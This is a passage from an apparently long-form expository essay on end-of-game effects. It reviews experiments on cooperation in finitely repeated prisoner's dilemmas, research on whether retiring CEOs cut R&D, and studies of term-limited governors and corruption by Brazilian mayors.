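The game had a 60% chance of continuing after each round. Each player earned 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 33 and the cooperator 10. With these payoffs, two players who knew each other to be selfish could sustain cooperation only if the chance of continuing was at least 61%. Reuben and Suetens chose a slightly lower chance to reproduce the incentives of a game with a known end.

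In each round, the first mover chose what to do if the round was the last and what to do if it wasn't. The second mover made four choices, one for each combination of the first mover's choice and whether the round was the last. The computer then revealed whether the game was over and carried out the matching choices. A second mover who cooperates in the last round, knowing that the first mover has cooperated, cannot be doing so for the sake of later rounds.

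The experiment took place at Tilburg University in 2007 with 180 participants, of whom 60 played this version. The second movers' answers fell into these groups:

| Second mover's plan | If more rounds follow | If this is the last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
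| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other plans | | | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative choices. Strong reciprocity, which is conditional cooperation that continues into the last round, accounted for 14%. Most of the rest came from people who always cooperated. Across all plans, 21% of second movers would cooperate in a last round if the first mover had done so, compared with 48% when more rounds were to follow.

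Reuben and Suetens also used this design to divide up the 33-percentage-point drop in cooperation at the end. About 19 points came from first movers who stopped cooperating because they expected the second mover to defect. Another 14 came from second movers who had been cooperating only for the sake of later rounds. Less than one point came from second movers reacting to a first mover's defection. The first movers were mostly right to be suspicious, because if they had been misjudging conditional cooperators, the 14-point share would have been close to zero.

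There was no clear evidence that asking hypothetical questions made players more calculating. Cooperation rates in the main version did not differ significantly from those in two control versions, where players knew before each round whether it was the last. In one of these, the second movers also saw the first mover's choice before making their own.

The shares are rough estimates, because only 30 people moved second and 6% of them is about two people. Everyone played a single game, which lasted fewer than three rounds on average, and Reuben and Suetens suggest that more practice might have produced more strategic cooperation. Pretending to be cooperative also brought no advantage in such short games, since a reputation builder could expect 48.0 points and a constant defector 48.1, given how the first movers responded.

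In the four-week online experiment, a much larger share of players, 36 of 94, cooperated to the end. Part of the difference may be that the two experiments counted people with different motives. Some of the online players told Mao and colleagues that cooperating served their own interests over several hundred games, a motive nobody could have had in the single game at Tilburg.

### Gains too small to chase

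Selfish players who know that the others are selfish might also cooperate if they are content with doing almost as well as possible. The economist Roy Radner (1980) developed this idea for firms in a cartel in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*. In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by being the only one to change plans.

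Two grim-trigger players earn 30 points each over ten rounds of the standard game. The best reply to a grim-trigger player is to defect only in the last round, which earns 32. Over a thousand rounds, the totals are 3,000 and 3,002. The gain from defecting is always two points, so it adds less per round as the game gets longer. A player who won't change plan for less than a hundredth of a point per round would cooperate to the end of any game with more than 200 rounds.

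Whether players forgo a small gain from defecting depends partly on whether they compare it with the whole game or only with the rounds that remain. In the last round, the choice is between 3 points and 5, so a two-point gain no longer looks small. Players who consider only the remaining rounds will therefore defect eventually, but their willingness to forgo small gains can still stop the unravelling. Suppose both players plan to defect from round eight of ten. Either could gain two points by starting in round seven, or half a point for each of the four remaining rounds. If they consider half a point per round too small to matter, both will keep to the plan.

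The experiment by Embrey and colleagues counts against the version in which players consider the whole game. In their easy eight-round game, two players who cooperated throughout earned 408 units each. Defecting on a cooperator in the last round added 12 units, or 3%, and by the later games hardly anyone passed up that gain. The same 12 units are a 24% gain over the 51 units a cooperator could earn in that round alone.

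Small gains may matter more when a partner can respond almost immediately. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous games, points accumulated over 60 seconds, and in most versions both players in the median pair cooperated about 90% of the time.

Suppose that the standard payoffs are rates per minute and that your partner takes half a second to notice a defection and retaliate. Defecting first earns you an extra two points per minute for that half-second, or less than 0.02 points in all. After that you both defect, and you lose two points per minute for the rest of the game. If your partner would otherwise have cooperated to the end, you gain by defecting only in the final second. Even if your partner plans to defect slightly earlier, you have little reason to defect before they do.

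### Being told different endings

All of this assumes that the players know exactly when the game ends. As the first section mentioned, cooperation becomes possible in theory if the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves more broadly that players can then come close to any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. These outcomes include constant defection, so the proof shows only that players could cooperate, not that they will.

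Experimenters have created this kind of doubt by giving two players different information about the length of the game. One player received the true number of rounds, R, and the other received R − 5, but neither knew who had the true number.

Suppose your number is 10. Your partner's number is then either 5, and the game will last ten rounds, or 15, and it will last fifteen. You know it will be over by round fifteen. But a partner with 15 has to allow for a game of twenty rounds, and also has to consider that you might have 20 and be allowing for twenty-five. Both players know that the game will end, and each knows that the other knows it, but they have no shared last round from which to start the induction.

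The player with the lower number eventually knows more. If your number is 10 and the game goes on to round 11, you know it will end after round 15. Your partner, who has the correct number, 15, still thinks in round 15 that there may be five more rounds.

In this game, two selfish players can be in equilibrium either by defecting throughout or by cooperating until the second-last round. Many players kept cooperating after the round given by their own number. By then they knew when the game would end, so a selfish player could still gain from cooperating only because the partner did not know this. The result shows that people can cooperate without shared knowledge of when the game will end. In most of the experiments described so far, however, the experimenter told everyone the number of rounds, so this kind of doubt can hardly explain the cooperation there.

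### Guessing the last round against a robot

Players can also form their own ideas about when a game will end, even when it has no fixed last round. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (*Facing the Grim Truth*, 2026) discovered this by accident in an experiment where people played against a computer.

The computer followed the grim trigger. The players knew this, had to pass a quiz on it, and could see on the screen what the computer was about to do. They therefore had no reason to build a reputation, no partner whose welfare they might care about, and no need to defect first to avoid betrayal. They only had to compare points now with points later.

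Mutual cooperation earned the player 75 points per round and mutual defection 30. Defecting while the computer cooperated earned 120. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which the players also knew. The threshold at these payoffs is again 50%, so the best plan is to cooperate in every round if the probability of continuing is above 50% and to defect in every round if it is below.

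The first sessions involved 100 students and 149 online workers, who each played 24 games. Many cooperated for a few rounds and then defected for the rest of the game, as though they were trying to time their defection to the last round. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing. About 78% of the students and 69% of the online workers did it at least once. It also became more common with practice, rising from 10% of the students' games in the first half of the session to 14% in the second.

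In 2025 Duffy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 101 new students and longer games. One student played several games with an 85% chance of continuing after each round. Such games last between six and seven rounds on average. In one game, the student cooperated for five rounds and defected in the sixth, which turned out to be the last, and made 45 points more than by cooperating throughout. In a later game, the student again defected in round six, but the game went on until round fifteen, and the student lost 360 points by defecting.

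The likely reason is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event becomes more probable because it hasn't happened for a while. A game with an 85% chance of continuing after each round is no more likely to end after round six than after round one, but players may well feel that it is.

Some of these defections were unintentional, as players made many mistakes. Just over half of the students and online workers in the first sessions cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points. But carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain why people defected near the end. Cooperation declined as a game went on among people with above-median scores on a test of reflective thinking, in both the student and online samples. It didn't decline consistently among people with lower scores.

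These results complicate comparisons, such as Dal Bó's, between games of fixed length and games that end at random. If players anticipate an end in the random games too, these comparisons will tend to understate the effect of a known ending. A player who stops cooperating with a human partner in round six of a game without a fixed end may also just expect the game to end soon, without having fallen out with the partner or expecting a betrayal.

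The robot experiment also suggests some caution about attributing cooperation to goodwill. When the chance of continuing was 10%, about one in ten students and one in four online workers cooperated with the computer in round one. At 40%, where defecting was still the better plan, more than half of each group did. Cooperating throughout at 40% earns an expected 125 points, against 140 for defecting, and people may need a difference larger than 15 points before they notice the mistake. Some people who cooperate with a human partner in a last round may likewise be confused or acting out of habit.

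### When a player's past is visible

If selfish players cooperate to pass for conditional cooperators, they should have less reason to do so once their partner can see their past behavior. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Their players moved one after the other in games of known length, and the experimenters showed the first mover how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment.

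A player whose record shows repeated defections near the end can no longer be mistaken for someone who would never betray a partner. According to the reputation model, a first mover who sees such a record should not cooperate. But overall cooperation went up when the records were visible. First movers trusted partners with cooperative records more but did not trust partners with bad records less.

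This is the most direct evidence that reputation building isn't the whole explanation. Doubt about the partner can't be essential to cooperation if people cooperate more when they have less doubt. A simpler explanation would be that people cooperate as long as they expect the partner to cooperate for a while, whatever the partner's reasons. A good record strengthens that expectation, and so does the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat computer in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. This doesn't explain why bad records didn't reduce cooperation, though first movers may have expected little cooperation from strangers anyway.

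### Which explanation fits which finding

Reputation building best fits the effect of a game's length. When Embrey and colleagues doubled the number of rounds without changing the payoffs, first-round cooperation rose by about 40 percentage points. In the worked case above, pretending is worthwhile in a four-round game if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 14%, but 7% is enough in an eight-round game. It is hard to see why four extra rounds would matter so much if people cooperated purely out of goodwill. Reputation building also explains the sharp fall in cooperation at the end, and the answers at Tilburg show that many people do plan to cooperate only while more rounds are to come.

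But concern for reputation can't explain why the resilient cooperators kept cooperating in round ten, when a selfish player has no reputation left to protect. Those who cared about fairness or their partner's welfare still had a reason to cooperate.

The two explanations support each other, because selfish players gain from pretending to be unselfish only if they might meet someone who really is. Very few such people may be needed. Under simplifying assumptions, Reuben and Suetens calculate that a selfish second mover in their game should build a reputation if more than 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators. The share in experiments is commonly far higher, so a minority of strong reciprocators can lead a much larger number of selfish people to cooperate until near the end.

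The idea that players tolerate small losses is most convincing for the one-minute games, where a player gains almost nothing by defecting first. It explains less in games of eight or ten rounds, where players soon learn to take the gain from defecting in the last round. Players' guesses about when the game will end best explain why they stop cooperating with a perfectly reliable robot partner partway through a game with no fixed end.

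None of these explanations by itself predicts that experienced players will defect earlier and earlier, as they did in the easy eight-round game. The reputation model could allow for this if beginners overestimate how many of their partners are conditional cooperators and lower their estimate after each late betrayal. By the rule above, a player whose estimate drops from 40% to 20% would need at least eight remaining rounds, rather than four, to be sure that cooperating is worthwhile. The estimate would not fall to zero, because players would still meet resilient cooperators.

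## Do chief executives neglect the long term before they retire?

In the laboratory, a player who defects in the last round takes the partner's points at once. A chief executive (CEO) who is about to retire can gain at the shareholders' expense more slowly, by cutting spending that would pay off only in later years. The cuts raise this year's profit, and often this year's bonus, and the CEO will have left before they hurt the company. Economists call this the horizon problem.

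Researchers have mostly looked for such neglect in research and development (R&D), because of how companies report that spending. Under US accounting rules, a company must deduct its R&D costs from profit in the year it spends the money, although the benefits may last five to ten years (Du and Lin, 2011, *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions*). If the company buys a machine instead, it deducts the cost gradually over the machine's life.

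### A good project and a smaller bonus

Suppose a company can spend $10 million on research this year and earn an extra $5 million a year from it in years three to six. The CEO's bonus is 2% of each year's profit.

| | This year | Each of years 3–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in profit | −$10 million | +$5 million | +$10 million |
| Change in bonus, CEO retiring this year | −$200,000 | none | −$200,000 |
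| Change in bonus, CEO staying ten years | −$200,000 | +$100,000 | +$200,000 |

At an interest rate of 8%, the later income is worth $14.2 million today, so the project makes the shareholders $4.2 million better off. A CEO who expects to stay gains from it too, but one who retires this year loses $200,000 by approving it. If the $10 million were spent on a machine whose cost the company spreads over ten years, this year's profit would fall by only $1 million and the bonus by $20,000. A CEO who wants a large final bonus therefore has more reason to cut research than machinery.

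Owning shares can weaken or strengthen a retiring CEO's reason to reject the project. If she owns 1% of the company and investors recognise the project's value before she sells, her shares gain $42,000. That is less than the bonus she loses, and she would need to own nearly 5% to come out ahead. If investors look only at this year's profit and she sells on the day she leaves, her shares give her a further reason to reject the project.

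### Does research spending fall?

*Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (1991) made the horizon problem well known. Dechow and Sloan examined firms in industries with substantial continuing R&D and found that CEOs spent less on it during their final years in office. The cuts were smaller among CEOs who owned shares in the firm. Dechow and Sloan found no matching fall in investments whose cost companies spread over several years, a pattern one would expect if CEOs were protecting a bonus. They also found no evidence that the cuts were associated with poor company performance.

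*Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover* (Murphy and Zimmerman, 1993) offers a different explanation, which is poor performance. A company in trouble may cut research to save money and also replace its CEO. Research spending would then be low before many departures even if no CEO had thought about leaving.

Murphy and Zimmerman used data from Forbes magazine's pay surveys for 1971 to 1989. According to Du and Lin, departing CEOs in these data did not reduce R&D in the year they left or the year before, but their successors cut it in each of their first four years. After accounting for company performance and its influence on whether the CEO left, Murphy and Zimmerman found no significant link between a CEO's departure and spending on R&D, advertising or equipment.

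Murphy and Zimmerman also divided the companies by how well they had been performing. R&D and advertising fell around the change of CEO at companies that had been performing poorly, but did not change significantly at the others. The horizon problem predicts the clearest cuts before routine retirements, since those CEOs know in advance that they will leave, but Murphy and Zimmerman did not find this pattern.

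Other researchers found no cut in R&D during CEOs' final years. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Gibbons and Murphy (1992) expected CEOs to invest less in their last years because profit-based bonuses are an important part of a typical CEO's pay. They found instead that R&D and advertising tended to be highest then. According to Liu and Liu's (2020) review, *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee*, Butler and Newman (1989) also found no reduction in R&D when they compared companies whose CEO was in the final year with matched companies.

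Spending can be high in a CEO's final years even if there is a last-period effect. Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, found that companies tend to disinvest early in a CEO's tenure and invest more later. Suppose a research budget grows under one CEO from $80 million to $110 million and would have reached $120 million in the final year, but the CEO approves only $112 million. That is still the highest budget of the CEO's tenure, but it is $8 million lower than it would have been.

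### Why the studies might disagree

The choice of companies could explain part of the conflict. Dechow and Sloan chose industries where research budgets are large enough for a cut to noticeably raise profit. In a company that spends little on research, a retiring CEO can hardly raise a bonus by cutting it, so a broad sample may contain many CEOs who have little to gain from such cuts.

Mixing CEOs who left for different reasons can also bias the result in either direction. A CEO whom the board dismisses without warning did not know the end was coming, so including such cases dilutes any effect of a foreseen departure. But boards often dismiss CEOs when business is bad, and companies cut research then, which can make the effect look larger than it is.

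Even a planned retirement may not be a CEO's final round, because former CEOs can go on to sit on company boards. Lammertink's master's thesis, *The CEO career horizon problem* (2022), reviews a study by Brickley and colleagues (1999) of which former CEOs did so. Their chance of a seat on their old company's board depended mainly on how its shares had performed, while their chance of a seat elsewhere depended mainly on reported profits. A CEO hoping to join another company's board therefore has an extra reason to raise profits before leaving, while one who wants to stay on as a director has a reason to care what investors think of the company's prospects.

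### Different CEOs, or the same CEO over time?

In *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, Cazier (2011) found that most earlier evidence of R&D cuts came from comparing different CEOs at the same time. Companies with older or longer-serving CEOs spent less on R&D than those with younger or newer ones. But research-heavy companies also tend to hire CEOs with more of their careers ahead of them, as Lammertink explains.

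Companies that spend little on research may choose older CEOs. This selection effect can make CEOs seem to neglect research as they approach retirement, even if none of them changes spending. For example, a software company with a 45-year-old CEO might spend 15% of its revenue on research and a cement company with a 63-year-old CEO might spend 1%, with both shares unchanged for twenty years. Voters' choices create a similar difficulty for studies of politicians.

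Cazier avoided this problem by following the same CEOs over time, in a broad sample from the S&P 1500, an index of US companies. He found no evidence that they reduced R&D as retirement approached. Lammertink tried several methods on 290 large US companies between 2010 and 2020. When he compared each CEO only with the same CEO in other years at the same company, R&D spending rose as retirement approached, the opposite of what the horizon problem predicts.

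This method can't easily separate the effect of a shrinking horizon from anything else that changes steadily over time, because each year brings a CEO one year closer to retirement. If research budgets are growing across the economy, for example, a modest cut by retiring CEOs could be hard to see. Cazier accepts that his results don't rule out horizon effects altogether.

The selection problem also makes evidence on the results of corporate research harder to interpret. In *Horizon problem and firm innovation*, Cho and Kim (2017) used ten years of data on 681 US companies and found fewer breakthrough innovations under CEOs with short career horizons. These CEOs may have avoided ambitious projects, but companies that depend on breakthroughs may also prefer to hire younger CEOs.

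### What boards do about it

The average cut could also be small because boards of directors expect the problem and prevent it. Cheng (2004) studied how companies award stock options, which give a CEO the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Liu and Liu report that, in Cheng's study, changes in R&D spending and in the value of the CEO's yearly options tended to move together when the CEO was close to retirement, but not when there was no reason to fear short-sighted decisions. Boards may therefore have been rewarding CEOs near retirement for protecting research.

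Liu and Liu tested whether the kind of board matters, using 13,606 yearly observations of S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2011. CEOs in their last two years before retirement were more likely to reduce R&D if they were powerful within the company or if the directors had served for a long time. The average change in R&D could therefore be near zero even if companies with weak supervision make cuts. However, companies with powerful CEOs may also differ from others in other ways that affect R&D.

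Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, argue that shareholders may themselves want less research before a CEO retires. A company's accounts show its R&D spending, so a CEO cannot cut it secretly, but the CEO can hide bad news about a project. For example, if the CEO learns privately that a new drug will fail, stopping the project would reveal this and lower the share price. A CEO who is about to sell shares and leave may therefore keep funding it. The larger the research programme, the more the CEO gains by hiding such news, so shareholders in their mathematical model prefer a smaller programme in the CEO's last years.

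Their example is the drug company Eli Lilly. Its R&D spending fell from 20.75% of revenue in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007, around the time CEO Sidney Taurel retired, and then rose to 21.13% under his successor. The pattern fits their theory, but it fits the bonus explanation equally well. The ratio can also fall without any budget cut, if sales grow faster than research spending.

### Contracts with an end date

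Retirement dates are often vague, and a researcher may learn only afterwards when a CEO intended to leave, but many employment contracts have a written expiry date. *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, an article in the management magazine strategy+business, describes a 2011 working paper by Moqi Xu, who collected 3,717 contracts and summaries of employment terms from 2,371 US companies, covering 1989 to 2008.

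Investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year of a fixed-term contract and by another 9% in the last year, a total drop of about 16%. CEOs with five-year contracts spent 20% more on capital projects in the first year than in the last. Xu could follow the same CEO through a contract, so these figures don't simply reflect differences between companies that hire young and old CEOs.

A company that plans to expand may offer its CEO a longer contract. To separate the contract's effect from the company's plans, Xu used differences between US state courts, which can influence contracts but have no obvious connection to a particular company's investment plans. In *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts*, she reports that CEOs with more time left on their contracts invested more. *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* reaches a similar conclusion from a regulation that limited the length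 of CEO contracts. An additional year of contract led to higher-quality innovation, and CEOs with longer contracts put more resources into exploratory research.

But many CEOs nearing the end of a contract hope to renew it, so they don't see the last year as a final round. Good results that year may bring them several more years in the job. They may cut investment because they want a future at the company, whereas the horizon problem concerns CEOs who no longer have one. *The Contract Year Phenomenon in the Corner Office* found that CEOs manipulated reported profits more aggressively while renewing their contracts than at other times. Xu's estimate probably mixes CEOs who expect to leave with CEOs who are trying to stay.

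This may also explain why Xu's findings seem to contradict the investment cycle that Pan and colleagues describe. In Xu's data, investment is highest early in a contract, while in theirs it is lowest early in a CEO's tenure. A CEO who stays for fifteen years may go through several contracts, with investment dipping before each renewal but rising overall.

Lower investment does not always hurt shareholders. Xu found that CEOs with short contracts made fewer but better acquisitions, and argues that long contracts make it harder to dismiss a CEO who spends money badly. *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts* (Cziraki and Groen-Xu, 2019) examined 3,954 fixed-term contracts and found that companies became less risky as the CEO's contract ran down. Whether this benefits shareholders may depend on whether the CEO is cutting back on foolish risks or giving up promising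 projects.

*Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which a CEO plans less far ahead as the end of the simulation approaches. The CEO's decisions then fit better with the department heads' incentives, and the company performs better. But the simulation ends soon afterwards, so the results don't include any later harm to the company.

### When executives can sell sooner

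One kind of horizon is how long a CEO expects to stay, and another is how long until the CEO can turn shares and options into money. Options usually vest after several years, which means the CEO cannot exercise them before then and loses them by leaving early.

A change in US accounting rules led many companies to remove this delay suddenly. From 2005, FAS 123-R required companies to count the value of stock options as an expense, including older options that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the expense for those older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. More than 700 companies did so, according to *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016). They avoided expenses averaging 23% of their net income and shortened the horizon of their executives' incentives by 80%.

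Sautner and his co-author Tomislav Ladika measured R&D and capital spending together. They estimate that companies that accelerated more options cut investment more, and that the median accelerating company cut it by about $14 million. CEOs exercised three times as many options as before and sold most of the shares they received. The share of CEOs who left voluntarily rose from 6.9% to 11%, and Sautner suggests that more of them were leaving before the harm from the cuts showed. They may also have left because unvested options no longer gave them a reason to stay.

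Most of these CEOs were not about to retire, so the study avoids many of the problems of comparing people who leave with people who stay. But companies chose whether to accelerate the options. A company that expected a poor year had a reason to avoid the accounting charge and a separate reason to cut investment, so the estimate could be too large.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, found that companies reduced investment when more of the CEO's shares and options were due to vest soon. Boards usually set vesting dates years in advance, so a company's current investment plans are unlikely to have determined them. Together, the two studies are good evidence that CEOs invest less when they can soon sell their shares, whether or not they are close to leaving.

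### Do shares in the company help?

These results complicate Dechow and Sloan's finding that share ownership reduces the cuts in research spending. Shares make a CEO care about the company's long-term results only if she must hold them until those results arrive, or if investors can judge the company's prospects correctly before she sells. In Ramanan and Gong's model, research spending falls before retirement even if the CEO owns the whole company, because she sells it when she leaves.

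Owning shares can also make a CEO more cautious. Lammertink reports that Matta and Beamish (2008) found that CEOs nearing retirement made fewer international acquisitions, especially if they had more shares or more valuable unexercised options. A CEO with most of her savings in the company may prefer to protect its share price in her last few years rather than risk a large acquisition. She may also worry that a failed acquisition late in her career could damage her legacy.

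### Spending too much instead of too little

Some departing CEOs may spend more company money on themselves. In *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China*, Fang, He and Conyon (2018) studied 1,278 listed Chinese companies that changed CEO between 2003 and 2011. They measured managerial slack, which is administrative spending, including travel, cars and entertainment, above the level expected for a company's size, industry and other characteristics.

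Slack was about 4% higher in a CEO's last two years than in the two years before, at the same company. When Fang and colleagues left out dismissals, the increase was 3%. These increases amount to 2.3 to 3.1 million yuan of extra spending a year. The increase was 15% at companies where independent directors held no more than a third of the board seats, and 2% where they held more. It was also larger at state-owned companies. The increase was statistically significant only at companies whose CEO owned no shares, but in a regression, the difference between these companies and the others was not significant.

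Extra administrative spending lowers profit, so a CEO trying to maximise a last bonus should reduce it. The Chinese result therefore fits a different form of the horizon problem, in which the CEO stops controlling costs or takes benefits while they are still available. A short horizon can lower or raise spending, depending on what the CEO gains from each, so researchers need to know how a CEO is paid before counting a change in spending as evidence of a short horizon.

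Liu and Liu report that Kalyta (2009) found that CEOs whose pensions depended on company performance used accounting adjustments to raise reported profit before they retired. Wells (2002) found no such adjustments before CEOs left in Australian data. The retirement date may therefore matter less than whether the last years' results determine how much the CEO receives.

### How large and how general is the effect?

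There is little reason to expect the average company to cut research sharply before a CEO's ordinary retirement. Dechow and Sloan's finding still deserves some weight for research-intensive industries, but studies that follow the same CEOs over time have not confirmed it more broadly. A cut is more plausible where directors are weak and the CEO can collect a reward before the consequences become visible.

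The evidence is stronger that CEOs reduce investment when their contracts are running out or when they will soon be able to sell their shares, and the estimated reductions are large enough to matter to a company. But these estimates don't isolate the effect of having no future at the company, because many of the CEOs with expiring contracts are seeking another, and many whose shares are about to vest will stay for years.

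## Do politicians behave worse when they cannot be re-elected?

Term limits legally bar politicians from standing again after a fixed number of terms, so everyone knows years ahead which term will be the last. The end is less clear for CEOs, who often retire on a vague date, and many of whom hope to renew a contract that is running out. Political scientists use the term "lame duck" for an office-holder who is certain to leave, whether because of a term limit, a lost election or a decision not to run.

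On average, politicians who cannot be re-elected do somewhat less of the work that the public can see, and in Brazil they steal more. Their votes and budgets change less consistently, and some of those changes may benefit the public.

### How elections control politicians

The theory of electoral control goes back to the economist Robert Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973) and the political scientist John Ferejohn's *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986). Voters can't see how hard a governor works, but they can see the results and refuse the governor another term if those results fall below some standard.

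Suppose a term in office is worth 10 points to a governor, minus 4 if she works hard enough to satisfy the voters. In her last permitted term, she gets 10 if she takes it easy and 6 if she works hard, so she takes it easy. In the term before, taking it easy gets her 10 but ends her career, while working hard gets her 6 now and 10 in the next term, so she works hard.

Voluntary retirement is a poor test of this theory because some politicians leave when they have tired of the job or expect to lose, and they might have worked less hard anyway. A term limit forces out energetic and lazy politicians alike, on a date they didn't choose.

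If all politicians were equally able, however, the governor's plan would fail. Voters know that she will take it easy in her last term, so they should always replace her with a newcomer who would still be working for re-election. A governor who foresees this has no reason to work hard in her first term either, and electoral control unravels in the same way as cooperation in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Voters need a reason to keep a governor who is about to slacken, possibly that she has already proved good at the job.

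### Why survivors may do well without another election

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) puts this reason into a mathematical model. Some politicians are competent and others are not, and voters can't tell them apart in advance. An incompetent governor never achieves a good result, while a competent one always does if she works hard and sometimes does if she doesn't. Voters re-elect a governor only after a good result, so everyone who reaches a second term is competent.

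In the example below, half of all candidates are competent, and a competent governor who makes little effort has a 60% chance of a good result. The example leaves out the possibility, included in the model, that a competent governor becomes ineffective while in office.

| Governor | Chance of being competent | Effort | Chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term, cannot stand again | 50% | Low | 30% |
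| First term, can stand again | 50% | High | 50% |
| Second term, cannot stand again | 100% | Low | 60% |
| Second term, can stand again | 100% | High | 100% |

The voters now have good reason to re-elect a governor who will work less hard, because she still has a 60% chance of success, while a hard-working newcomer has only 50%. She would have succeeded every time if she could have stood again, but a researcher who compared her with the newcomer would conclude that lame ducks perform better.

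To measure the incentive effect, which Alt and colleagues call accountability, a researcher has to compare governors who have won the same number of elections. In the example, first-term governors who can run again do 20 percentage points better than first-term lame ducks (50% against 30%). Measuring the effect of competence requires comparing governors with the same incentives. Second-term lame ducks do 30 points better than first-term lame ducks (60% against 30%). In practice, this second comparison mixes selection with experience, because second-term governors have also had longer to learn the job, and Alt and colleagues do not try to separate the two.

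### Taxes and spending under US governors

Besley and Case (1995) ran the best-known early test in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, which covered the governors of US states from 1950 to 1986. They found that taxes and spending changed when a term limit barred the governor from running again, but only under Democrats. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2006) report the overall difference in *Accountability, Selection, and Term Limits*, an earlier draft of their study. States with lame-duck governors spent $14 more and collected $7 more in taxes per resident, in 1982 dollars, although the tax difference was not quite statistically significant.

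Besley and Case later extended their data to the mid-1990s and found that the difference had gradually faded. They suspected that some factor missing from their analysis had changed how governors behave.

Alt and colleagues argue that the kind of governor who faced a term limit changed. In 1950 most lame-duck governors were in their first term, because their states barred governors from serving two terms in a row. Many of these states later moved to a two-term limit. Alt and colleagues report that the share of lame ducks in their first term fell from 70% to 5%, and that the others had all won re-election at least once.

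The study tested this explanation using data from 1950 to 2000 on 14 states that switched from a one-term limit to a two-term limit. The table compares two groups of governors with first-term governors who could not stand again.

| | First term, can stand again (accountability) | Second term, cannot stand again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per resident | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
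| State taxes per resident | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.058 points lower | 0.068 points lower |
| Yearly economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher |

All the differences are in the direction the model predicts, though the 0.45-point difference in growth could be due to chance. The two effects are about the same size, which would explain why Besley and Case's result faded. If 70% of lame ducks are in their first term, these estimates imply that lame ducks spend about 3.6% more on average than first-term governors who can stand again. If only 5% are in their first term, the gap shrinks to 0.9%, even if no governor's response to a term limit has changed.

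One weakness is that the longer term limit may have attracted better candidates. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, point out that first-term governors would then do better after the switch even if the hope of re-election had no influence on them. Alt and colleagues found that new governors' political experience increased by slightly less than two years, which was not statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis without the governors in office when the law changed, since a state might have changed it to keep a popular governor. The estimates stayed about the same or became larger.

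Low taxes and low spending are also debatable signs of good conduct. Besley and Case treat keeping both down as a form of effort, but a voter who wants better schools might disagree. Growth and borrowing costs are less open to this objection.

### Theft by Brazilian mayors

Stolen money is a clearer measure of misconduct. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) compares first-term and second-term Brazilian mayors in office from 2001 to 2004. Since a constitutional change in 1997, mayors have been able to serve up to two terms in a row. The study uses reports from a programme, begun in 2003, that audits how local governments spend federal funds. From these, it measures the share of federal money that each municipality lost to rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated invoices.

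They start from a model in which voters can't tell honest mayors from corrupt ones. A corrupt mayor in his first term has a chance to gain an amount r by acting against the voters' interests. If he takes it, voters see the poor result and replace him. If he lets it pass, he wins a second term, in which he can expect to gain μ from corruption and also enjoys holding office, which is worth E to him. He therefore holds back if

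r ≤ δ(μ + E),

where δ is the weight he puts on the future. For example, if he expects to steal $60,000 in a second term, values the office itself at $40,000 and has a δ of 0.9, he will turn down any bribe of up to $90,000 in his first term. In his second he will take whatever he can get. This is the reputation building that Kreps and colleagues described, with a corrupt mayor passing for an honest one.

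In the audits, first-term mayors stole a 27% smaller share of federal transfers than second-term mayors. The average municipality received about $2 million in transfers, and second-term mayors stole roughly $55,000 more.

Second-term mayors may have won re-election because they are politically skilled, and that skill could also make them better at stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and the difference in corruption remained. It also remained when they compared towns where the incumbent had barely won a second term with towns where the incumbent had barely lost to a newcomer. Fouirnaies and Hall object that a mayor who will later win a second election still differs somewhat from one who has just narrowly won it, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

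Another possibility is that mayors learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out, but the gap persisted when they compared mayors with equal political experience. If mayors were learning to cheat, they should also get better at violations that voters are less likely to notice, and those did not follow the same pattern.

The difference in corruption between mayors who could be re-elected and those who could not was small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, but 9 percentage points in towns without local media. This is somewhat surprising, because voters need information to punish a corrupt mayor. Perhaps exposure and the threat of prosecution restrain mayors in any term, so the prospect of re-election matters most where those restraints are missing.

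Some second-term mayors may also have hoped to continue in politics. They could run for mayor again after sitting out a term, but only 12% won the office back in 2008, and only 9% ran for higher office. If that hope made some of them behave better, the true effect of being unable to run in the next election is larger than 27%.

### Work in US state legislatures

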